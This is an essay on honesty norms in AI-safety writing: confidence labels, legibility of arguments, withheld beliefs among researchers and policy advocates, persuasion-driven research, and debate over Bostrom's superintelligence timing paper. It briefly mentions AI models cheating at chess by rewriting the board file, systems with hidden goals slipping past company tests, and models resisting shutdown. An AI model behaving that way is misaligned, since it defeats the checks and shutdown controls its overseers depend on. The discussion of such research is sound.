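Some authors value epistemic status notes mainly because they make it easier to publish. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel (2018) describes a well-researched essay she had written, which claimed that totalitarian government might make sense at a very small scale. She could argue the opposite equally well, and her intuition favoured it, so she left the essay in a folder for years. Then she found she was happy to discuss the idea with a friend, because she could tell him how little confidence she had in it, and realised she could do the same on her blog. She says she first used the notes as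 a "hack" for sharing half-baked ideas, and finds readers' praise for them hilarious.

Rice explains in *Belief* that publishing a page usually implies that the author believes it strongly enough to publish it, which discourages people from posting unconventional ideas. A notice stating how strongly the author believes the page removes most of that implication, although a hostile reader can still conclude that anyone willing to publish the idea must be a heretic.

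The notes can also help authors think. Raemon mentioned Sarah Constantin, a blogger who had written a post far more confidently than she felt. When people complained, she said she found it harder to think while checking whether each sentence sounded modest enough. A note would have let her write freely and still be honest about her confidence.

Readers also gain from this, since they see ideas that would otherwise go unpublished. But the author saves effort by leaving some of the work to them. If she labels 5,000 confident words "just exploring", readers have to find the weak steps she already suspects.

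### Claims a reader can partly reject

Elizabeth Van Nostrand judges a piece by how easily a reader can check it. She used to test a few claims from each non-fiction book she read before spending much time on it, and noticed that some authors made this far easier than others. She named this quality in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), on her blog Aceso Under Glass. In a legible work, a reader can identify the claims the conclusion depends on and see how to check them.

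A work with a checkable argument may still be wrong. As an example, Van Nostrand makes up a precise figure for English GDP in 1700 and attributes it to a particular reading of tax records in a particular source. The figure is nonsense, but anyone can look up the source and find that out. The statement "Historically, England was rich" is much closer to the truth, but it gives a critic nothing specific to check.

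Van Nostrand's best example is Carol Dweck's book *Mindset*, which she thinks is very wrong. Dweck describes exactly what she told the children in her experiments, including that they had solved at least 80% of the problems, whatever their real scores. Van Nostrand can therefore object to that specific lie, and other critics can ask whether changing a few words of praise could have such large effects. She contrasts this with American and international health agencies, which said early in the pandemic, without giving a source, that covid couldn't be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. By her account, a researcher later spent dozens or hundreds of hours tracing the number, probably to studies of tuberculosis. The agencies were confident, so a confidence label wouldn't have helped.

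If an author says she believes Y because of X, a critic can argue about X. If she gives no reason, he has to imagine and answer every reason she might have, so he will often give up. Van Nostrand points out that authors who argue clearly therefore attract criticism that vaguer ones escape, which punishes the wrong people.

Legible arguments also allow partial agreement. Imagine that Ruth puts the chance that a company builds a system with undetected hidden goals by 2040 at 50%. If she gives only that number, a sceptic can accept it or not. But she could break it into three steps. She gives 90% to a company building a system capable of hiding its goals, 80% to training leaving such a system with goals nobody intended, and 70% to the company's tests then missing them:

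0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%.

A reader who trusts the tests more than Ruth does can keep her first two figures, change the last to 30%, and get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 22%. He and Ruth then know that they disagree about testing.

Readers need clear definitions as much as clear steps to check an argument. Van Nostrand had admired James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states, for its clear sourcing. When she checked its date for the first walled state, she found that the preface, introduction and first three chapters never defined "state". Much alignment writing likewise fails to define "AGI". An author who says she is 80% confident that AGI will arrive by 2035 tells readers very little unless she explains what would count as AGI.

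Muehlhauser would agree with most of this, and Van Nostrand asks authors for explicit numbers and accepts "gut feeling" as a basis for a belief if the author labels it. They differ more over whether honest labeling is enough. Muehlhauser is satisfied if an author admits that she can't share her reasons. Van Nostrand accepts that an early idea may deserve protection from sharp criticism, but says this limits the calls to action an author can base on it. She wants people to object more often when a call to action isn't legible enough to its audience. Her rule is better for an essay that ends by calling for a law.

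### Expertise that resists explanation

*Limits to Legibility*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that this standard can make reasoning worse. It compares human experts to AlphaGo, the Go program, which combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that evaluates positions. The search is easy to write out, but the network's evaluations come from a huge number of games and nobody can easily explain them. An expert who has to justify a similar judgement may invent a reason afterwards. If a critic refutes that reason, the expert will either keep her conclusion, because it never depended on the reason, or abandon a good judgement because the reason she invented for it was bad.

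The post applies this to Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose disagreements about alignment often come down to "taste". A newcomer reading their arguments is like a novice watching two Go masters disagree about a position, except that the newcomer can't ask them to play it out. The post suggests describing the experience behind an intuition and how often similar intuitions have been right. For example, someone who doubts that a productivity system will help a colleague might say that she has met a hundred similar people on courses, and that her feelings of this kind have been right more than half the time.

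This is a sound objection to demanding a tidy argument for every belief, but it helps alignment writers less than Go masters, because alignment has no equivalent of the finished games AlphaGo learned from. An alignment writer who honestly described the experience behind her intuition would often have to admit this, and her readers would be right to give the intuition less weight.

### What "80% confident" leaves out

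Three authors, Joan, Martin and Petra, each write "80% confident" above the same claim. Joan reached 80% by her own reasoning. Martin reached 50% by his, then moved to 80% because a colleague says 90%. Petra also reached 80% by her own reasoning, but she wants governments to license AI companies and has left out the arguments that might weaken support for this.

A reader who has already taken the colleague's 90% into account needs Martin's 50%, but can't get it from the note. The reader can't learn about Petra's omissions from the note either. Being able to check the reasoning helps less here than it did with Ruth's three steps, because the reader could check every argument in Petra's essay and find it sound, yet still not know what she left out.

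Van Nostrand treats legibility as part of a wider practice she calls epistemic cooperation, in which authors also point out weak evidence, volunteer their biases and give reasons why people might disagree. Muehlhauser puts fair presentation first among the things a reader wants to know about, but none of his three main recommendations requires an author to say that she wrote to persuade. She can say so in a free-text note. In one example from the EA Forum explainer, an author arguing for a meat-free diet admits to "highly motivated reasoning". Petra could write, "80%, by my own reasoning. I want a licensing law, and I have left out the arguments about what it would cost."

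## The case for saying publicly what one believes and aims at

Petra left out arguments that might have reduced support for her licensing law. Critics within AI safety complain more often about authors who leave out their alarming views. Such an author thinks AI may well kill everyone and wishes the companies would stop, but she publishes a moderate piece in favour of safety reports and shares the rest only in private. Like Petra, she can follow the norms on impressions and confidence and still mislead her readers.

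### The charge of cowardice

The angriest version of this complaint is *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. They had discussed a halt to AI progress with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and people repeatedly told them that a halt would be great but wasn't feasible, so they would argue for something that was. These people thought nobody would take their moderate proposals seriously if they admitted to an extreme view, so they would be tactical about what they said while avoiding outright lies.

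Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever the motive. They also distrust the motive, since silence gains people influence. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to meet certain safety conditions as its models become more capable. They say many safety people endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that a saner world would stop AI development. Others then told Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue.

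Each person who keeps quiet about what they believe makes it harder for the next to speak up. Suppose that 60 of 100 leading researchers privately want AI progress to stop. Five say so, while the other 55 publicly praise scaling policies, as do the 40 who really prefer them. A politician's adviser who counts public statements will find 95 researchers in favour of scaling policies and five in favour of stopping. Anyone who speaks up now joins a fringe of five, but if 50 had already spoken, she would be joining half the field. Each of the 55 may be right that speaking alone would lose her influence and change nothing, but this is because the others are keeping quiet too.

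Leahy and Alfour want people to publicly state their true beliefs about grave matters. They imagine the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy announcing that a sane world would stop and that, if ours doesn't, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Safety staff at the companies would repeat the message, some of the companies' leaders would follow, and everyone could then coordinate on a plan. Leahy and Alfour admit that the first to speak would suffer for it in the short term. Their argument also depends on many people privately holding this belief, and their only evidence for that is their own conversations.

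The most popular reply on the EA Forum, by a commenter called Daniel, said that most people wouldn't call this lying and that the post would have been better if it had used "mislead" instead. He also denied that supporting one's second choice is dishonest. In his view, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't hide her preference elsewhere. Another commenter complained that people attack the wording of unpopular arguments to avoid their substance.

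### Asserting, withholding and stressing

The quarrel over the word "lie" is hard to settle because the debate runs together three acts, which break different norms.

| Act | Example | Norm it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting what one disbelieves | Ruth, who believes the risk of catastrophe is 20%, tells a minister that it is negligible. | The ordinary rule against lying. |
| Withholding a belief | Ruth recommends safety reports and never mentions that she would like AI development to stop. | Candour about grave matters, if readers will take her silence for contentment. |
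| Choosing which true things to stress | Ruth talks to the minister about cyberattacks, which worry her a little, because he will understand them. | Reasoning transparency, if she lets him think this is her main reason, and disclosure of aims, if she hides why she chose it. |

Nobody in this debate defends saying things one believes are false. Withholding a belief is harder to judge, because everyone keeps most of their beliefs to themselves and nobody minds. It misleads when the audience would expect to be told. Readers who know that Ruth studies catastrophes will assume that if she wanted the whole industry to stop, she would have said so. Aird's norms don't help these readers, because they cover only how she should label the beliefs she chooses to report.

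Choosing what to stress is a normal part of teaching and writing. A lecturer who starts with the easiest example deceives no one, and neither does Ruth if she tells the minister that cyberattacks are the simplest of her worries to explain. She breaks Muehlhauser's rule about showing which considerations matter most only if she presents cyberattacks as the reason she came. Authors can also choose a date for its effect, which is why people disputed the year in the title of *AI 2027*.

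Most of the people Leahy and Alfour describe were withholding some of their beliefs and emphasizing others. By calling all the behavior they describe lying, Leahy and Alfour group someone who openly settles for less than they want with someone who tells a minister that there is nothing to fear. But they are right that a predictable false belief does the same damage whether or not anyone lied to produce it.

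### Silence in Washington

Soon after the post appeared, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez discussed it in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. Jimenez had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and used to have a similar rant, but she had become more sympathetic to people working with government since moving to Washington. She had heard second-hand of someone whose congressional office took them less seriously after they brought up existential risk. She also found that explaining how AI might take over took a long time, and that many steps lay between that idea and the policy she was recommending. She was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and spend the rest of the meeting on terrorists, bioweapons and cyberattacks.

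Habryka objected to people who deliberately obscure what they believe and whom they know, not to people who merely leave things unexplained. He often fails to explain his own work to contractors, some of whom think he runs a web-development start-up. His example of deliberate obscurity was Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND think tank, at a Senate hearing. A senator who had himself mentioned apocalyptic risks asked how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny said he didn't know. Habryka heard this as evasion. It would be close to a lie if Matheny had a rough estimate in mind, but many informed people have none, and we can't tell from the answer alone whether he did.

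The two also disagreed about hiding connections to effective altruism. Some AI governance people had asked Jimenez to play down their friendship if anyone asked how they knew each other. She resented that an honest answer would then look like a betrayal, a small example of Leahy and Alfour's mechanism. Habryka accepts secrecy under a dictatorship, or about being gay where society is hostile, because other people would respond unreasonably to the truth. He thinks effective altruists lost any similar excuse when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by one of their most prominent donors, collapsed in a huge fraud. He also fears a McCarthy-style purge if officials discover a hidden network on their own. Jimenez settled, for the time being, on a milder rule, under which people needn't volunteer their affiliation but must answer honestly if asked and mustn't ask others to play it down. Her rule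 would also work for many withheld beliefs, at least in conversation, but the reader of an essay has no chance to ask.

Jimenez also worried about tone. People in AI governance often say that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that policy should balance innovation and safety. She wouldn't call this lying, but people who talk this way don't sound as if they think everyone might die, and officials may repeat the phrase "catastrophic risk" without taking even a 10% chance of it seriously.

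Both distrusted the accusers. According to Habryka, Alfour had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they made diplomacy with the company harder. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture. If Habryka's account is right, Alfour had recently used the tactics he was condemning. That would make him a poor judge of other people's characters, but it wouldn't affect the argument about the downsides of candour.

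### Reasons chosen for the audience

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, was unusually open on the 80,000 Hours podcast about stressing arguments other than the one that motivated him. He had entered the field to defend open-source AI, because he worried that a few companies might otherwise become far too powerful. In public he tended to write about innovation and the spread of technology instead. He believed those arguments too, but he chose them because they suited the discussion at the time.

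One annoyed listener recorded a twelve-minute rant, which he turned into an essay about public intellectuals in general. His standard was what a reasonable reader would infer about the world and about the author's beliefs. He didn't accuse Ball of lying, but he thought readers would have taken Ball's published reasons for his real ones. He also cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who regretted that, early in the covid pandemic, she told her family what she thought before she told her readers. He argued that one sentence would have been enough in each case. Ball could have said which argument moved him and then given the others.

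Others doubted that it was so easy, because public figures who keep voicing unpopular opinions may lose the audience that makes their opinions matter. Ball might never have gained any influence if he had opened with his fears about the distant future, and one defender argued that good communicators match their message to their audience. Another suggested a standing disclaimer, in which an author tells readers to assume that she picks her claims to improve the discussion and that they don't give a complete picture of her beliefs. A critic replied that this disclaimer would usually be false, because most people stay quiet out of convenience and caution, not to improve the discussion. Readers also wouldn't know which claims it applied to.

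Ball's choice does little harm to readers who weigh his arguments about innovation on their merits, since he believes those arguments and they may well be sound. But it leaves readers who defer to him, or who want to predict what he will support next, with the wrong information.

Ball also said that he would bet on his expectations about AI in financial markets, but would need more confidence to recommend policies that affect many people. The listener objected to this too, but it is easier to defend. A writer can reasonably require more confidence to propose a law than to make an investment, as long as he tells readers what he expects and why he isn't recommending policies based on it.

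### Staff at the AI companies

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Buteau and Bagiński (2025) ask for candour from people with more to lose, namely those who joined AI companies to make them safer and who privately consider the race unacceptably dangerous. They want these employees to say publicly that a saner world would agree not to build such systems until someone knows how to do it safely. The employees needn't call the present situation insane. Those with influence should also try to make sure that colleagues can speak without official retaliation, and should say publicly if the company refuses.

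One argument for speaking publicly is that silence lets people hide self-interested motives. Someone who joins a company for the salary can hint at the same noble, secret motives as a sincere colleague, and nobody can tell the two apart. Buteau and Bagiński therefore want the community to praise people who join and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and say nothing.

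A safety researcher at Google DeepMind answered that he disagreed. He thought a ban had little chance politically, and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or cost him influence inside the company. He asked readers to remember that people may stay silent because they disagree, not only because they are corrupt. Other comments in the discussion support this point. A commenter who works on capabilities at OpenAI opposed any pause and said the odds of superintelligence killing everyone in the next few decades were tiny. Another, who does similar work at Anthropic, called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. Nobody could have guessed these views from the two people's jobs, which is a reason to ask employees to speak and to avoid assuming the worst of those who haven't.

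Authors sometimes stay silent because of their employers. The DeepMind researcher expected that staff who said inflammatory things on podcasts would lose permission to appear on them. He admitted that listeners to his own interviews might draw some wrong conclusions, but thought this an acceptable tradeoff, and said audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't saying everything they think. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers and blog posts involved an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how things would look. An author who can't say what the reviewers removed could often still say that her employer reviewed the piece.

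In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, quoted his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then confirmed publicly that he and others there believe AI could kill all humans. He "personally" put the chance above 10% within the next decade, as quoted by International Business Times in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He was referring to future systems, and added that current models aren't an extinction threat and that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

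Staff may also find it easier to speak together. The DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees called publicly for everything to shut down. Scripps News reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that nearly 1,400 employees signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government to regulate AI and slow its pace. They asked for less than a shutdown, so the letter doesn't prove him wrong, but it fits Leahy and Alfour's claim that candour is easier when others are candid too.

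Sincere fear can still be mistaken. Willison (2026) links to a reply to Coxon in which the software engineer Bryan Cantrill recalls causing unjustified panic among less technical peers when he was young. His story is a good reason for insiders to say how sure they are and what they are relying on, as Hubinger partly did.

### Whether blunt talk works

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks that people who hold back their views on AI danger for tactical reasons are making a tactical mistake. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and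 that this could begin in as little as three years.

Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what one thinks the main problem is, which a person can do politely and while admitting that others may disagree. "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" passes his test. "We can all agree that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons" fails if the speaker's main fear is superintelligence. A company researcher can pass by saying that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that he is building the technology anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. The bioweapons sentence would be candid from someone who worries most about bioweapons, so applying the test to a text requires knowing what its author believes.

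Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, to make it much more explicit about extinction. They didn't, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that an even milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians mistook the bill for red tape on a normal industry, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto is consistent with both explanations. In the comments, he recalled thinking at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public discussion, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. An advocate who wants the bill passed can therefore reasonably choose different words from one who wants the public to understand the danger.

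Soares's newer evidence is the praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities they wrote to replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. People who dislike a book rarely write a blurb for it, so endorsements alone are weak evidence of what the average official thinks. The national security result is better evidence because it counts everyone they approached in that group, but the group is tiny, and nobody showed similar people a milder book for comparison.

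People also disagree about the timing. The drafter pointed out that what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023, and a commenter thought officials had become receptive mainly because AI had improved. Habryka suggested the field could have spoken out at least a year earlier than it did, but Jimenez doubted anyone could have done so before ChatGPT without the ridicule people feared. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, thinks policy groups worry about respectability because they believe their job is to persuade, even though most politicians have never heard of the extinction risk.

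Candid statements won't always be alarming. One of Soares's commenters said that, for someone who puts the risk around 25%, a campaign to stop AI could make things much worse in many possible worlds. He compared it to Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but wrong about what would follow. He couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without adding details. Another commenter replied that people like him often tell outsiders that stopping is naive and leave out that they would stop if they could. The first commenter agreed that he had sometimes done this, and said he was trying to mention that part more consistently.

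### What openness costs an institution

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, called it mind-blowingly arrogant for large foundations to keep their reasoning confidential. He thought useful knowledge was spread so widely that a funder should publish everything and invite comments, and that it had little to lose by doing so. More than nine years later, in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, he explained why he now saw fewer benefits and greater drawbacks in public discourse, by which he meant public writing that aims at the truth, as opposed to advocacy or fundraising.

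He was most surprised by how small the benefits were. His staff had published their reasoning in detail for nearly a decade, and he could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed their views. Nearly all the valuable criticism came from a few well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually knew the staff. Careless publishing could damage relations with these critics. He had also learnt how much a good reputation helps with hiring and access to experts, and how many people look for lines to quote in bad faith. He accepts that a cynic could say he valued openness as an outsider and stopped when he became an insider, and he thinks this is partly true.

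Speaking openly has more ordinary drawbacks. In a 2014 post about transparency, Open Philanthropy explained that an honest account of its own results nearly always meant discussing the organisations it funded, and that some drafts took weeks or months to negotiate. A charity could withdraw from GiveWell's review, and GiveWell might then publish only that the charity had declined to take part. This protects the charity but still lets readers know that something is missing, which they can't tell when an author quietly withholds a belief.

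Karnofsky still values public discourse. Writing clarifies his thinking, and he doesn't see how the next generation of informed critics can develop if every serious conversation is private. One commenter added that Karnofsky had mostly considered how publishing affects his own organisation. Although a funder learns less from publishing as it becomes more expert, everyone else learns more from what it publishes.

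Karnofsky's account justifies an institution in choosing its subjects and staying out of many arguments. It is a much weaker justification for speaking on a subject while leaving out the institution's main belief about it. His own guidelines are stricter than that, since he tries to convey the nuances of his thinking and, when others ask him to change a draft, won't write anything he doesn't believe is true and fair.

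### Research done to persuade

An experiment can also serve an aim its readers don't know about. Palisade Research, a non-profit, studies worrying behaviour in AI models and tries to explain AI's dangers to the public. In a forum discussion of its work, one person had assumed that Palisade mostly asked people what they thought and gave them information they might find useful, but Palisade's side corrected him. In 2025 its staff held about 65 test sessions, in which they explained the AI situation as they saw it to small groups of mostly paid participants. They noted what confused people, revised the material and tried again. Only about three of the sessions were guided by the participants' own curiosity. The sessions were meant to help Palisade make videos and similar products that would clear up common misunderstandings.

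Another commenter said that you could roughly guess Palisade's research results by asking what evidence might support its views, which would suggest that the work was advocacy or motivated research.

Palisade replied that all researchers have expectations. A group that believes cigarettes cause cancer will want to show it, and outsiders could predict its results, but a good group will still report negative findings and avoid overstating the others. Palisade says it doesn't think current models pose the dangers it fears most, and it publishes its transcripts and code. Its researcher expected some models to cheat at chess by rewriting the file that recorded the board, but couldn't predict which ones would, and some found tricks nobody had foreseen.

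This is a good defence of the experiments, but the commenter's question is about how the researchers chose them. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that models have some worrying tendency or don't. If a group would find a striking example 90% of the time when the tendency is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, its success should move him to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

But if the group would keep trying new set-ups until it found an example 80% of the time even without a general tendency, the same result should move him only to

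0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The transcripts could be flawless in both cases. He can still learn from the surprising details, such as which models cheated and how often, because the group's views didn't determine them. Also, one genuine example is enough to show that a model *can* do something, however long the search took.

To judge anything broader, a reader needs to know what the group hoped to show and how hard it looked. A full disclosure, with invented numbers, might read:

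> We think future AI systems could escape human control, and we hope this study will persuade policymakers to act. We looked for situations in which current models resist shutdown. We tried 20 and found resistance in three. The other 17 are in the appendix. We don't think current models are dangerous.

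## The case for publishing arguments one does not fully endorse

A philosopher can publish an argument whose premises she doubts, and few of her colleagues would call it cowardice. She may want to know where a popular assumption leads, or to show that a standard objection to it fails. People who accept the assumption can use her result even if she doesn't accept it. Similarly, Ruth's 60%, which assumed no new regulation, would be useful to an official who expects none, even if Ruth expected plenty.

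Philosophers disagree more about a further step, in which an author drops the "if" and asserts a conclusion she doesn't believe.

### Must authors believe what they publish?

In *Publishing without belief* (2019), Alexandra Plakias argued that philosophers don't need to believe what they publish. In one of her examples, a philosopher publishes a convincing reply to an objection to an ethical theory he doesn't hold. In another, a graduate student publishes an argument against a popular position that she suspects is correct. Plakias thinks neither has done anything wrong. A rule requiring belief would mostly silence cautious people, because someone who takes disagreement among philosophers seriously will often doubt her own view, while an arrogant colleague would keep publishing.

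Buckwalter (2023) defends the rule in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*. He applies it only to a paper's thesis and main evidence, and he exempts conditionals. People form beliefs largely in response to evidence, so he thinks a claim is slightly more likely to be true if its author believes it. Readers also depend on an author's sincerity for things they can't easily check, such as how she collected her data or whether she has summarised her opponents fairly. He thinks both of the authors in Plakias's examples could still publish if they qualified their claims. The first could say that he believes one objection to the theory fails, without saying that the theory is true.

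In 1907 and 1908 the physicist William Bragg published articles saying that X-rays might be, or almost surely were, made of material particles, but his letters suggest he believed only that this was the best model available. The philosophers Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright use the case to argue that scientists needn't believe their conclusions. Buckwalter concludes that Bragg was trying to publish only what he believed, citing the hedges in the articles and Bragg's remark that he had no right to claim more.

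In a later paper, *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* (2022), Plakias answers that an author's belief is a poor guide to the truth. She cites evidence of "advocacy bias", in which people who have to defend a position become more convinced of it and worse at spotting its flaws. An author may therefore believe her thesis because she wrote the paper. Plakias adds that hedging doesn't help an author who lacks trust in her own judgement more than she lacks evidence. Other rules already cover real misconduct, such as publishing what one knows to be false or pretending to have read things one hasn't.

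The philosopher Will Fleisher would let authors start a debate by advancing claims they don't believe, but not when readers will take those claims on trust, as in an encyclopedia article. Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, finds even this too permissive. An author who doubts her own claim usually has a reason, and if that reason bears on the claim, leaving it out withholds something relevant from readers. Basu (2024), in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, compares academics with journalists, who also face pressure to publish that can distort what they write.

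Buckwalter's paper is a philosophical argument, and he says that nobody has systematically investigated whether academics accept such a rule. The nearest evidence is a small survey in *Strong Public Claims May Not Reflect Researchers’ Private Convictions*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles. Researchers rated how plausible they found a claim before and after studying it. The "before" ratings ranged from 20 to 75 out of 100, and the median researcher's data roughly tripled the odds that the claim was true. Someone who started at 50% would have ended at 75%, still believing the claim but less strongly than a confident title suggests. These figures are rough because the respondents were recalling their earlier opinions with hindsight.

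Sarıhan's position seems the most useful for alignment essays. It lets an author explore an assumption she rejects, as long as she tells readers why she rejects it. Plakias is right that fellow specialists can judge an argument without knowing what its author believes. But many people read an alignment essay to find out what to support, and they will take a conclusion in the author's own voice as her advice.

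### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Bostrom (2026) therefore surprised many of his readers by asking, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, when superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) should arrive if only people alive today count. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective. On this view, the harm of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would include the years of life that eight billion people lost, but not the lives of later generations who would never exist.

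The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

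(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The 1,400 years matter a great deal here. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

In practice, people could also launch later, after more safety research. In his timing model, Bostrom weighs the falling risk of catastrophe against the deaths that occur during the wait. As an approximation, if life expectancy is 40 years and the death rate is constant, about 2.5% of people die each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than 2.5% of its current value.

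Suppose safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. At a risk of 50%, waiting a year lowers the risk to 45% and raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. That is a relative increase of 10%, which is well worth a year. Once the risk is down to 20%, waiting another year lowers it to 18% and raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. This relative increase is exactly 2.5%, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. People who start at 50% should therefore wait about nine years. If research cut the risk by only a hundredth each year, they should launch immediately, even at 50%, because waiting a year would raise the chance of success by just 1% in relative terms.

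This explains one of the odder results in Bostrom's paper, that very slow safety progress favours an early launch. Very fast progress does too, because the risk soon becomes small. The best delay he finds is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow, and it is often zero when the initial risk is low. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life count for less to them. Bostrom concludes in the abstract that for many settings the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

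The 2.5% depends on the person-affecting assumption. For someone who gives overwhelming weight to future generations, deaths among the living barely affect the calculation, and the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), under the same rule she would wait until the risk from AI had fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, this would take about 37 years instead of nine. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003, when he argued that even very long delays that made extinction less likely could be best from an impersonal perspective, which also counts future people.

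### Where the paper states its limits

Readers can find the limits of the analysis in several places:

- The subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People".
- The abstract says that the paper takes "a person-affecting stance" and sets aside simulation hypotheses and other "arcane" considerations.
- A section on the evaluative framework says that a complete evaluation is out of reach, defines the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for future work. It also calls the arcane considerations relevant and important.
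- The summary of the first results repeats the phrase "from a mundane person-affecting perspective".
- The version on LessWrong disclaims support for any particular policy, as one of its critics there acknowledged.

Other sentences lack this condition. The abstract opens with "Developing superintelligence is not like playing Russian roulette" and then compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In the body, Bostrom writes that "a better analogy is a patient with severe heart disease" who is deciding whether to have an operation. But when a patient dies in surgery, the rest of humanity survives. The comparison works only if the only loss in a catastrophe is the patients' remaining years, which is the assumption in question.

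In the subtitle, the abstract and the framework section, Bostrom says which perspective the calculation takes, but not whether he holds it. He addressed that in the comments on LessWrong, writing that he wouldn't argue for the person-affecting stance as the correct one, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, like a faction in a "moral parliament", and that ethics may be so complicated that people have to study one part at a time.

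### The dispute in the comments

Oliver Habryka replied that the paper didn't read that way. He thought it treated the person-affecting perspective as a reasonable main basis for society's decisions, when readers most needed to know how strongly the conclusion depended on that perspective. By the same reasoning, he argued, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. He said a reasonable paper would have stated its main assumptions up front.

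Bostrom asked, "More up front than in the title?" Habryka answered that "considerations for existing people" is not the same as a person-affecting view, because existing people care about what happens after they die. His point about the subtitle is fair, since a parent who reads it could reasonably expect the paper to count her wish for humanity to continue.

Bostrom's main defence was that working out the consequences of a serious theoretical position is standard practice in philosophy, and usually a healthy one. His earlier papers had done this for an impersonal perspective, which he thought was even further from how governments decide things, and he asked whether Habryka would condemn those too. Another commenter said the newer paper's position was particularly worth studying because people often seem to justify building AGI on exactly those grounds.

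Habryka agreed that such work is valuable, but complained that Bostrom's paper didn't keep to the usual "if X then Y" form and repeatedly made statements that sounded like final judgements. He quoted a sentence calling surgery the appropriate analogy, and noted that it had no "ifs" or "buts". He also doubted that this was only a matter of presentation. He was fairly confident that Bostrom gave the person-affecting view a major role in his own thinking, and offered to bet on it. Bostrom's disclaimer doesn't settle this, because an author who doesn't believe a view is the whole truth might still give it a weight of 5% or 45%.

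Habryka's charge is accurate for some of Bostrom's sentences but not all. When Bostrom writes that people alive today can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, he is making a factual claim that someone who cares mainly about future generations could accept. The surgery analogy and the abstract's statement that high risks of catastrophe are often "worth accepting" are different because they are claims about what people should do. Buckwalter's rule leads to the same conclusion. Bostrom presumably believes that high risks are often worth accepting *if* only existing people count, so he can publish that in good conscience. Without the condition, it is a claim he says he wouldn't argue for.

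Habryka also said that the choice of ethical framework trivially determines the answer, which goes too far. The person-affecting view strongly favours an early launch, but the best delay under it can be zero or nearly a decade, depending on the starting risk and the pace of safety research. People who hold that view couldn't have known this without doing the calculations.

Jan Kulveit, another critic, was more worried about how people would use the paper. He predicted that they would quote it in a "motte-and-bailey" way, using the surgery metaphor to support a bold but vague claim that faster is better, then retreating when challenged to a more modest one, a correct calculation with almost no relevance to policy. Kulveit also objected that the calculation leaves out preferences ordinary people have, such as wanting the world not to end.

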